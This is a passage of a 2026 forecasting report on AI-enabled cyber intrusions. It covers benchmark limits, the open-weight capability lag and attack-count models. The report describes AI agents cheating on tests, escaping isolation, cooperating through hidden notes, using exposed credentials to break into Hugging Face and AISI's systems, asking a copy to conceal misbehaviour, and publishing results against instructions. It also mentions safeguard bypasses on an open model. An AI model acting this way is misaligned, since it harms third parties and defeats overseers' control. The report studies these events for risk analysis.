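1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^20,000 ≈ 57 percent.

The six aren't independent, since four came from the same test. OpenAI's models and environment were also different. But the calculation shows that a forecaster needs both a propensity and a number of runs, neither of which was public on 10 July.

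**Cooperation among agents** surprised even one of the outside investigators who studied the attack at OpenAI. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had launched several helpers, but she found that hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had worked together. She had seen reports of agents leaving notes and thought the reports might be garbled. She knew from the start that an attack had happened and which company's models were responsible. It would be unreasonable to expect a forecaster without that knowledge to have guessed the scale on 10 July, when benchmarks mostly tested one agent or one small team at a time.

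**Containment** depends on a developer's own network, which no public benchmark covered. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, was online by 9 July. It said that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that OpenAI's safeguards put barriers along that chain. But these barriers were meant to stop people from misusing the model, and OpenAI had turned off some of them for its hacking tests, so a reader could easily have become too confident about containment.

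**The choice of target** was easier to reason about, although no benchmark measured it. Agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred it might host material related to their tasks. Anyone who expected agents to cheat could have listed the sites that host benchmark material, with Hugging Face near the top.

### Warning signs that outsiders could see

The best public warnings about what models would choose to do came from people who had observed their behavior. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May, covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to shut down in the coming months. This was the closest any of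 the warnings came to a dated forecast, but it concerned agents establishing themselves inside a developer rather than attacking another company.

On 26 June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model included exploits in its submissions to reveal hidden tests. METR estimated the model's 50 percent time horizon on software tasks at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. OpenAI had also told METR that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

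METR nonetheless found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that worse tendencies would probably come to light too. It also said that ability was the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. Both judgements were reasonable at the time and show how the same evidence could support a calm forecast. R&D World covered the findings in early July, so they weren't obscure.

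Two other signs were reports of AI escaping, or trying to escape, restricted environments. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that an early version of Mythos Preview, when asked to break out of such an environment, reached the internet and emailed a researcher to report its success. On 7 July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quoted David Slater of the security company Armadin, who said that agents were trying to escape their test environments with whatever keys they could find. He added that testers were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

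The ExploitGym paper had already acknowledged that some tasks might be impossible. Someone who read both it and METR's June evaluation could have predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would try to cheat on ExploitGym, perhaps by attacking the test environment. Predicting that it would break into another company required a further inference, and the only public precedent was an escape that a human had requested.

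### Warning signs that only insiders had

Much stronger evidence existed in private.

| Event | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| An agent made by the security company XBOW broke into a system and stole credentials during a lab test | About December 2025 | 22 July |
| Claude models broke into three outside organisations during tests | April onwards | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents left notes for one another and reached the internet | May | August |
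| An OpenAI model escaped its restrictions to post a result | Weeks before 20 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI's agents took control of an internal server | 26 June–4 July | August |
| A model tried to get into AISI's test infrastructure | Before 21 July | 21 July |

The AISI case resembles the Hugging Face attack most closely. AISI had misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. No information leaked, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. AISI published the case the same day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. If AISI had published it a month earlier, it would have been the best public evidence for the second claim.

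XBOW sells agents that probe clients' systems with permission. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that in XBOW's case, staff had forgotten to turn on the agent's guardrails. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the OpenAI model that escaped to post a result. Its instructions were to share its results only on the company's internal messaging system. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its restrictions, then posted the results on a public software site, where other people saw and reused its method. Outsiders could see the result but not that the model had escaped to publish it. Earlier models had stopped at the same obstacle. OpenAI acknowledged that its existing pre-deployment tests had missed this kind of behaviour.

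OpenAI had even more specific signs before July. On 8 May, an agent that had accidentally been given an impossible task tried to reach the internet through the server that supplied software packages. Five days later, another agent that couldn't find a file guessed that its task came from Hugging Face and used somebody's exposed login token to look for it there. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package server, and an internal team had noticed the disallowed access and the message board. Even after responders had dealt with the agents' takeover of that server in early July, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet understand how much the communication among agents mattered.

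For someone who knew all this, the second and third claims were no longer forecasts, because OpenAI's agents had already chosen to break rules and its isolation had already failed twice. The only thing left to forecast was whether the agents would do serious damage to another company. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

OpenAI could also have collected some useful evidence before the attack. It reviewed past training runs only afterward, and found that agents had increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings, sometimes earning rewards for it. In one run, the sharing of unintended data among agents had also risen sharply. Both trends would have predicted an accident better than another hacking score.

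OpenAI may also have received explicit warnings. OODA Loop summarises a press report in which unnamed people said OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. Staff involved in testing and security were reportedly unsurprised. These accounts fit OpenAI's own timeline, but they date from after the attack, and nobody has published the warnings. A back-test can't score the warnings as forecasts without their dates and wording.

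### When a person supplies the intent

In the security tests and hostile attacks from September onwards, a person decides to attack and chooses the target, which makes the second claim easy. The third claim now concerns the victim's defences and the safeguards on the attacker's model. A fair test needs a new cut-off date, and 31 August is suitable because none of these cases was public by then. Forecasters already knew about the Hugging Face incident, so they could be nearly certain that a leading model could help a skilled person break into a technology company.

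The outcomes mostly agree. Hacktron got into OpenAI, and Cathedral got into Anthropic. One hostile agent failed at Perplexity but succeeded at two other companies. Attackers therefore succeeded at four of five targets, but the true success rate must be far lower, because bug hunters and thieves who fail rarely publish their attempts.

The Perplexity operation also shows the limits of benchmarks. The same agent succeeded at two companies and failed at the third. The model's score can't explain the difference, which was probably due to the companies' defences or luck. Cathedral's experience suggests the same, if Anthropic is right that the agents failed against Cathedral's own software before they got in through its suppliers' software.

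Benchmark scores can indicate that attacks are about to become cheaper or more likely to succeed. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard FrontierCyber challenges, and that its successful runs were substantially cheaper if the two models' token prices are the same. Most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, as did all those in the top category. A forecaster who read this in the autumn had good reason to raise the expected number of successful attacks, but no basis for predicting that Perplexity would be a target in late October, because that depended on a thief wanting free access to expensive models.

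### Hindsight and false alarms

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Many comments on the Hugging Face attack may reflect this bias. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) notes that experts had warned for years that AI would one day carry out sophisticated attacks. Those warnings gave no date, so they could not be proved wrong. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), the head of the security company Horizon3.ai said that his team had seen similar breakouts in 2019. He may well be right, but a public forecaster in July could not have used a private experience that he described in August 2026.

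IST has a better claim to foresight than most. In April and June 2025 it ran exercises in which an AI developer lost control of a model, and in February 2026 it published a scale for judging such events. But an exercise tests the response to an event that is assumed to happen, so it doesn't show how likely the event is.

Experts also disagreed because they were judging different claims. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, Oliver Buckley of Loughborough University said that the model had found "a path nobody anticipated". Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London said that such behaviour had been "documented for years". Both can be right, because Buckley was talking about the specific route the model took and Gkoutzis was talking about gaming tests in general.

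We can check for hindsight bias by asking what else the same evidence would have seemed to predict. On 10 July, high hacking scores were just as consistent with a gang shutting down a hospital or a spy stealing a leading model's parameters. If either had happened, commentators could have cited the same benchmarks.

A fair test must also count high scores that were not followed by an incident. Four models scored well above the earlier trend between April and July: Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose each score is treated as a warning that the model would take part in an intrusion at an AI developer by the end of July. That gives one hit and three false alarms, because only GPT-5.6 Sol is known to have taken part in one, and its part was small. The research model that carried out most of that intrusion had no public score, so it counts as a miss.

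Including victims of every kind improves the result only a little. Mythos 5 becomes a second hit because it was one of the models involved in Anthropic's accidental break-ins. Claude Opus 4.7 was also involved, though it had scored far lower on ExploitGym, perhaps partly because it tended to stop early. Four alarms are far too few to estimate a reliable rate, and some of the false alarms may only have been premature. Still, these results don't support the idea that the highest-scoring models cause the accidents.

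### Verdict on each claim

| Claim | An outsider on 10 July | OpenAI on 10 July | Intended attacks, from 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Foreseeable, except for the scale of cooperation | Foreseeable | Foreseeable |
| Choice | Cheating was foreseeable; attacking another company was only a possibility | Largely foreseeable, since agents had already used outsiders' credentials | A person chooses, so benchmarks don't matter |
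| Isolation, or the victim's defences | Not foreseeable from benchmarks | Already known to have failed | Depends on the victim, which benchmarks don't measure |
| Timing | Not foreseeable | A high risk for as long as the tests continued | Not foreseeable |

Barry was therefore right about ability, though his critics would be right that this was the easiest of the four claims. As a rough judgement, a careful outsider on 10 July could have given that first claim a probability of about 90 percent, and given an accidental break-in at any AI developer within three months a probability of less than 10 percent. Someone with OpenAI's internal records should have given such a break-in a probability several times higher than the outsider did.

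Forecasts of accidents should therefore rely mainly on how often models cheat, how many hacking tests developers run and how often isolation fails. Ability still matters, because a model that can't get past a barrier does little harm however often it tries. Forecasts of hostile attacks should give more weight to benchmark scores, but only for models that attackers can use.

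## Estimate how long a capability takes to spread

Most attackers can't use the best model on the day a developer finishes it, so a forecast for 2027 depends on how soon they get something as good. This delay is the capability lag, the time between one model reaching a level of ability and a later group of models reaching it. The lag depends on how attackers get the capability, so a forecaster should estimate it separately for each route. A rival company may build an equally capable closed model, but attackers would have to defeat its safeguards. Another developer may publish an open-weight model, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. Attackers can also steal or rent access to the original model, or build better tools around one they already have.

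### Rival developers

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on some of AISI's tests within weeks. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recounts that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on expert-level tasks, close to Mythos Preview's 68.6 percent. OpenAI is very unlikely to have copied Mythos Preview in 23 days, so the two companies probably made the same progress independently. AISI suggested that hacking skill may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, any strong enough general model will also be good at hacking, whoever develops it.

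OpenAI took longer to catch up at building exploits. GPT-5.5 was far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and a newer OpenAI model didn't beat Mythos Preview's spring score until the summer. The lag between rivals was therefore about three months for building exploits, compared with about three weeks for another set of skills.

A second closed model helps attackers less than its score suggests, because it has safeguards too. But attackers can try it when another company's model refuses a request, and it may answer.

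### How to measure the open-weight lag

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study from July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. For open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured 6 to 10 months. The method has three steps:

1. Run open and closed models on the same tests with the same token budget.
2. Find the leading closed model that did about as well as the open one.
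3. Subtract the closed model's release date from the open model's.

For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. AISI gave it five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, which test specific skills. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out 4.3 months earlier according to Clark's *Import AI 465*. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

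Those figures describe the best open model. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the narrow tasks. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it was released.

Other measurements give similar lags. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index to assess Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The newest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026.

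| Who measured, and on what | Open model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking tests | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 (August) | The leading closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
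| AISI, three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 5 months |

The estimated lag depends on the date it is counted from. An open model is closest to the leaders on the day it comes out, then falls further behind until the next one replaces it. If open models are L months behind at release and a new one comes out every T months, then on an average day attackers are L + T/2 months behind. With a five-month lag at release and a new model every four months, the average lag is seven months. This may explain some of the difference between AISI's figures and Epoch AI's, because Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from October and not from GLM-5.3's release.

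Lags in general ability are a poor substitute for these figures because the lag in hacking can be longer or shorter. Epoch AI found in May that open models had trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January, less than its later figure for hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was six months behind in general ability but four months behind in hacking.

### Why the lag is longer on simulated networks

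A small difference in reliability per step becomes a large difference in success rate on a long attack, because each step is another chance to fail. Suppose a closed model gets each step right 98 percent of the time and an open model 95 percent. On a five-step task, the closed model succeeds 90 percent of the time and the open model 77 percent. On a 32-step attack, those rates fall to 52 and 19 percent.

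This arithmetic explains why the gap in scores is wider on the 32-step attack, but not why the lag would be longer. Suppose a closed model from four months earlier also got 95 percent of steps right. It would complete the attack as often as the open model does, so the lag would be four months on both tests.

Open models may instead be further behind in an ability that only long attacks require, such as keeping to a plan for many hours. AISI can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of its plan. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects that open models handle unfamiliar work less well than their benchmark scores suggest. He has a commercial interest in this view because Anthropic sells closed models, but the results on simulated networks are consistent with it.

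The longer lag may also be partly an artefact of closed models' release dates. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, so its nearest match was Opus 4.5, which was more than two months older. A small shortfall can therefore add months to the measured lag. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

A forecast of attacks that AI runs largely on its own should still use the longer lag, because those attacks resemble the network test. The shorter lag suits attacks in which a person asks AI for help with one step at a time.

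### Kimi K3 and the complaint that tests underrate open models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

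| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave full control, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Step reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 on average | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones, of 10 | Not given | 1 | 6 or 7 for the best |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack the network. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate of about 2 to 40 percent. If the true rate were 10 percent, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

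A 44-point gap on ExploitBench may represent only a few months of progress, because the leading models are improving so quickly. In earlier tests, GPT-5.5 averaged 34 percent of the available points with occasional hints and 27 percent without. If the institutes scored Kimi K3 in the same way, it roughly matched GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. GPT-5.5 scored far below Mythos Preview on this benchmark, so Kimi K3 was more than three months behind the best model.

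Some users of open models object that the institutes' tests underrate these models. A model that writes a lot while it works may run out of tokens before it has shown all it can do, and some models need an unusual set-up to do well. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. But when it raised the limit on narrow tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, each open model still matched the same closed model as before. That is a good answer for narrow tasks but not for simulated networks, where running out of tokens is a more serious problem.

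Runs with equal token budgets can also differ widely in price. At advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore buy about 71 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run. DeepSeek V4-Pro is a weaker model, so many of those runs would fail, but the attacker needs only one to succeed.

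*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the institutes also turned off the US models' safeguards, so the scores don't show how Kimi K3 compares with what the public can use. It also warns that Kimi K3's overall hacking score rests on a single benchmark. The token limits, the prices and the disabled safeguards all make open models look less useful to attackers than they are. For a skilled attacker, the real lag is probably closer to four months than to seven.

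### Stolen access, attack tools and copied outputs

The lag can be zero when attackers use stolen or resold access. A thief with a customer's login details can use a new model on the day it goes on sale. The attacker who failed at Perplexity was trying to get this kind of access, and a few outsiders reached Mythos Preview while Anthropic was restricting it. Stolen access therefore gives some attackers the best models early, though developers can close the accounts. Open-weight models later give everyone slightly older capabilities permanently, because developers can't take the models back.

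Attack tools spread separately from models. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked an intrusion at an internet provider to CyberStrikeAI, a scaffold its makers intended for authorised security tests. The intruder was searching subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command investigators recovered, and spread to three more servers within 13 minutes. Microsoft called the techniques largely familiar and could not tell how the operator and the AI had divided the work. The case is therefore good evidence that criminals use such tools, but it gives little indication of how much the AI contributed.

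ThreatBook, which had bought CyberStrikeAI in September, discontinued it in late November because of the abuse. Within about a month, the intruder had replaced it with a modified version of another tool, ARTEX. The switch may have begun before ThreatBook acted, so we can't treat it as a response, but it still shows how little an attacker depends on any one tool. A forecaster should assume that withdrawing a popular tool delays its users by weeks at most.

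A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's outputs would contain few examples of advanced hacking for Kimi K3 to learn from. This explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, safeguards slow the spread of hacking skill to other models as well as to criminals.

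The delay did not last long. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. According to its Kimi blog, the model is Kimi K3 with much more computing power used in the later stages of training. AISI found that, on simulated networks, it matched a leading closed model from June. Moonshot therefore seems to have closed much of the gap within months, without building a new model from scratch.

### Did Mythos-level open models arrive on time?

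Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. If open models lag by 4 to 7 months, AISI's figure, an equally capable open model would arrive between August and November 2026.

That date was doubtful because a lag measured in June shows how long open developers took to reach an earlier level of capability. It predicts how long they will take to reach the current level only if the leaders have kept a steady pace, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index. If open models had continued along the old trend, they would have needed those seven months on top of the usual lag, for a total of 11 to 14 months, which gives March to June 2027. AISI warned in July that its lag did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump.

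The first serious candidate, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came near the start of the August to November window. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of safety checks with selected security partners.

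According to several sources, GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude this in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying a free competitor as dangerous, but Lambert (2026), who is sceptical that open models have done much harm, agrees about GLM-5.3's ability in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before the fixes reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

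The scores are less clear. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which better separates the top models, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, a little below Mythos Preview's 60 to 62 percent. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model but still behind the leading models. Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 7 months doesn't settle the question, because counting back from October gives roughly the date of Mythos Preview, while counting back from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February.

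For attacks on whole networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, is the better candidate. On three new ranges with stronger defences than AISI's older ones, it performed about as well as Mythos 5, which AISI treats as the best closed model of June. On one of them, Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten runs are too few to say which model is better. Kimi refused none of the tasks.

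Open models therefore came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits in late August, after almost five months, and probably reached its level at attacking networks by November, after seven months. Both dates fall within the August to November window, so the old lag still held after the jump, and adding seven months for the break in the trend would have been wrong. But this is one case, and the next jump may be harder to copy.

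### Whether restrictions buy time

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that limiting access to one model achieves less than policymakers expect, because so much hacking ability comes from the scaffold. In AgentFlow, an experiment it cites, changing only the scaffold moved success rates on a set of computer tasks from 20 to 80 percent. With an open-weight model, an automated search for better scaffolds led to the discovery of ten zero-days in a web browser.

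Good scaffolds take expertise to build, which could mean that restrictions still stop the typical attacker. The paper's own experiment supports this. A very small model inside a hand-built system found all nine flaws that the researchers had planted in a program, but it could not trigger any of them without the hand-built parts. The paper argues that governments and organised criminals already have such expertise, and that everyone else can use a scaffold once somebody publishes it. This argument is fairly strong, since more than 150 offensive scaffolds are already public, but it has limits because no known scaffold has enabled an open model to take over AISI's hardest range.

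The paper accepts that restrictions give defenders some time, and the GLM-5.3 case suggests how much. Anthropic's restricted release gave them almost five months before a similar exploit-builder became freely available. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had argued that open models were making such restrictions pointless. That was about two months early, because the best open model then was only at February's level. Fasano and colleagues say they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software with Mythos Preview. But finding flaws protects nobody until the fixes reach users, and Lee's Firefox exploits worked in that interval.

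Government restrictions have so far done little to lengthen the open-weight lag. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, less than three weeks later, after CAISI tested the models' safeguards. A ban like this stops attackers from using the restricted models and other developers from training on their outputs, but it doesn't affect open models that already exist.

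The US chip rule of 19 November could matter more. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing power entirely. If every open developer went from a release every six months to one every twelve, attackers would be three months further behind on average, even if each new model were as close to the leading models as before. The effect in early 2027 should be smaller, because developers release at different times and have probably already done much of the training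 for their next models.

China's draft export controls of 16 October cover 23 AI technologies, but they exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). As drafted, they would barely slow the spread of open models, but they would let Beijing hold back a particular model if it came to see open models' hacking ability as a threat to China. Axios reported in August that the US administration also appeared to be considering rules for open models. Neither government could recall weights that people have already downloaded.

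### When to expect an open model as good as GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy, came out in September 2026. The same calculation gives these arrival dates for an open model of equal ability:

| Assumption | Lag | Mythos Preview's level | GPT-6 Astra's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recent lag continues | 4–7 months | August–November 2026 | January–April 2027 |
| The lag returns to its 2025 length | 6–10 months | October 2026–February 2027 | March–July 2027 |
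| Open developers don't copy the jump | 11–14 months | March–June 2027 | August–November 2027 |

The last row assumes that GPT-6 Astra was about seven months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview was. Nobody has published a figure for GPT-6 Astra, so the row only illustrates the effect of a delay of that size.

No open model had reached GPT-6 Astra's level by early December. Like Mythos 5, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro failed to finish Zero Energy. Yet it scored 65.7 percent on a coding benchmark, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2 percent, according to Moonshot's Kimi blog. A forecaster who relied on coding scores would have wrongly concluded that an open model had already matched GPT-6 Astra.

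The first row deserves the most weight because the recent lag held for both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The chip rule and the size of OpenAI's latest advance are reasons to allow for a longer delay. As a rough judgement, there is a 50 percent chance that by the end of April 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that takes over Zero Energy, or an equally hard range, in at least half its runs. The chance rises to about 85 percent by the end of 2027. If Z.ai and Moonshot both publish new flagship models by April and neither gets much further on Zero Energy than Kimi K3.1 Pro did, the forecaster should move to the last row.

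## Turn capability into an expected number of attacks

Better models lead to more intrusions only if more people attack, they attack more often, or more of their attempts succeed. The expected numbers for a year are

successful intrusions = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success per attempt

reported intrusions = successful intrusions × chance of detection, recognition and publication.

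In a forecast of AI-enabled intrusions, "attackers" means attackers who use AI, so their number can rise as existing criminals adopt AI, even if nobody new takes up hacking. This growth is limited because adoption cannot exceed 100 percent. If adoption rose from 5 to 35 percent of attackers in a year, the number would grow sevenfold, but further adoption could not even triple it.

The invented figures below show why a gain in one factor can't reliably predict the total. In this example, one in ten successful attacks is publicly recorded.

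| Invented case | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Successes | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 5% | 100 | 10 |
| Ten times as many attempts | 100 | 200 | 0.6% | 120 | 12 |
| Modest gains in every factor | 150 | 40 | 7.5% | 450 | 45 |

In the middle case, AI agents let each attacker try ten times as many targets. Attackers were already trying the easiest targets, so most of the new ones are better defended and the average chance of success falls. As a result, ten times as many attempts produce only 20 percent more successes. In the last case, no factor more than doubles, but multiplying them gives a 4.5-fold increase (1.5 × 2 × 1.5).

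The equation counts break-ins, while this report's main tally counts operations. Better AI can double the number of break-ins while hardly changing the number of successful operations. Suppose an operation tries 50 targets, with a 5 percent chance of breaking into each. It would have 2.5 victims on average and a 92 percent chance of at least one. If better AI doubles the chance at each target, the average rises to five victims, but the chance of at least one rises only to 99.5 percent.

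Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the attackers who try most often may be the most skilled. Suppose 90 amateurs make 10 attempts each with a 1 percent chance of success, and 10 professionals make 110 attempts each with a 20 percent chance. Together they would be expected to succeed 229 times. Multiplying 100 attackers by the average of 20 attempts and the average success rate of 2.9 percent per attacker gives only 58. Calculating each group separately and adding the results is safer.

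### Nine attack scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025 by a team led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, models nine kinds of attack separately. In the simplest, an amateur redirects a company's invoice payments, and in the most advanced, a state agency steals weapons designs. The others are data theft with bought passwords, the theft of logins for resale, attacks that flood a website with traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large power utilities.

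The method has five main steps:

1. For each scenario, the researchers estimate the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. They use crime statistics and past cases, and a specialist reviews the result.
2. They divide the attack into stages from ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attackers' methods. The attack succeeds only if every stage does, so they multiply the chances, each of which assumes that the previous stage has succeeded.
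3. They match each factor to one of two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies paid outsiders to find.
4. They ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve every benchmark task up to a given difficulty.
5. A simulation repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them, which gives a distribution of annual damage.

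The paper's fully worked example is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. The nine uncertain stages are getting in, running code, gaining greater powers, exploring the network, moving to other machines, collecting data, keeping control from outside, sending the data out and encrypting files. Without AI, the chance of completing all of them is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 6.4 percent.

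The researchers assume 10 gangs that each make 200 attempts a year. Of those 2,000 attempts, they expect 128 to succeed, which at about $0.8 million each would cause $102 million in damage a year.

An AI that made the first stage certain to succeed would raise the overall chance of success from 6.4 to about 11 percent. An AI that raised the chance of success at each of the nine stages by a tenth of its current value would raise the overall chance to 15 percent. Testing only break-ins could therefore miss the more useful AI.

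The estimate of 200 attempts is much less certain than it appears in the calculation. Gangs don't publish their failures, so the researchers estimated the number of attempts in three ways. They got 150 from a gang's working capacity, 350 from its likely number of successes, and 400 from the income it needs to keep its members motivated. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers approached 43 security specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons at a workshop and revised their figures. Each person had to give estimates for 50 combinations of factor and benchmark task, so the researchers used human experts only for the small-company ransomware scenario. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet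 4.5 answer as five different security professionals, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

The simulated experts' estimates for small-company ransomware are below. Each cell gives the most likely value, with the 5th to 95th percentile in brackets.

| Factor | Attackers use the best AI of autumn 2025 | Attackers use AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
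| Gangs | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of success per attempt | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Annual damage | $103m ($9m–$1.7bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

The earlier 6.4 percent comes from multiplying best guesses, while the 1.6 percent is the peak of a lopsided simulated distribution, so the lower figure does not mean that AI makes attackers worse. The two columns are comparable with each other. Moving from autumn 2025 AI to AI that solves the hardest tasks nearly triples the most likely chance of success, but raises the number of gangs by only about half and attempts per gang by only about a sixth. The most likely annual damage roughly doubles. The uncertainty is far larger than this effect, since the top of the range for autumn 2025 is about 200 times the bottom.

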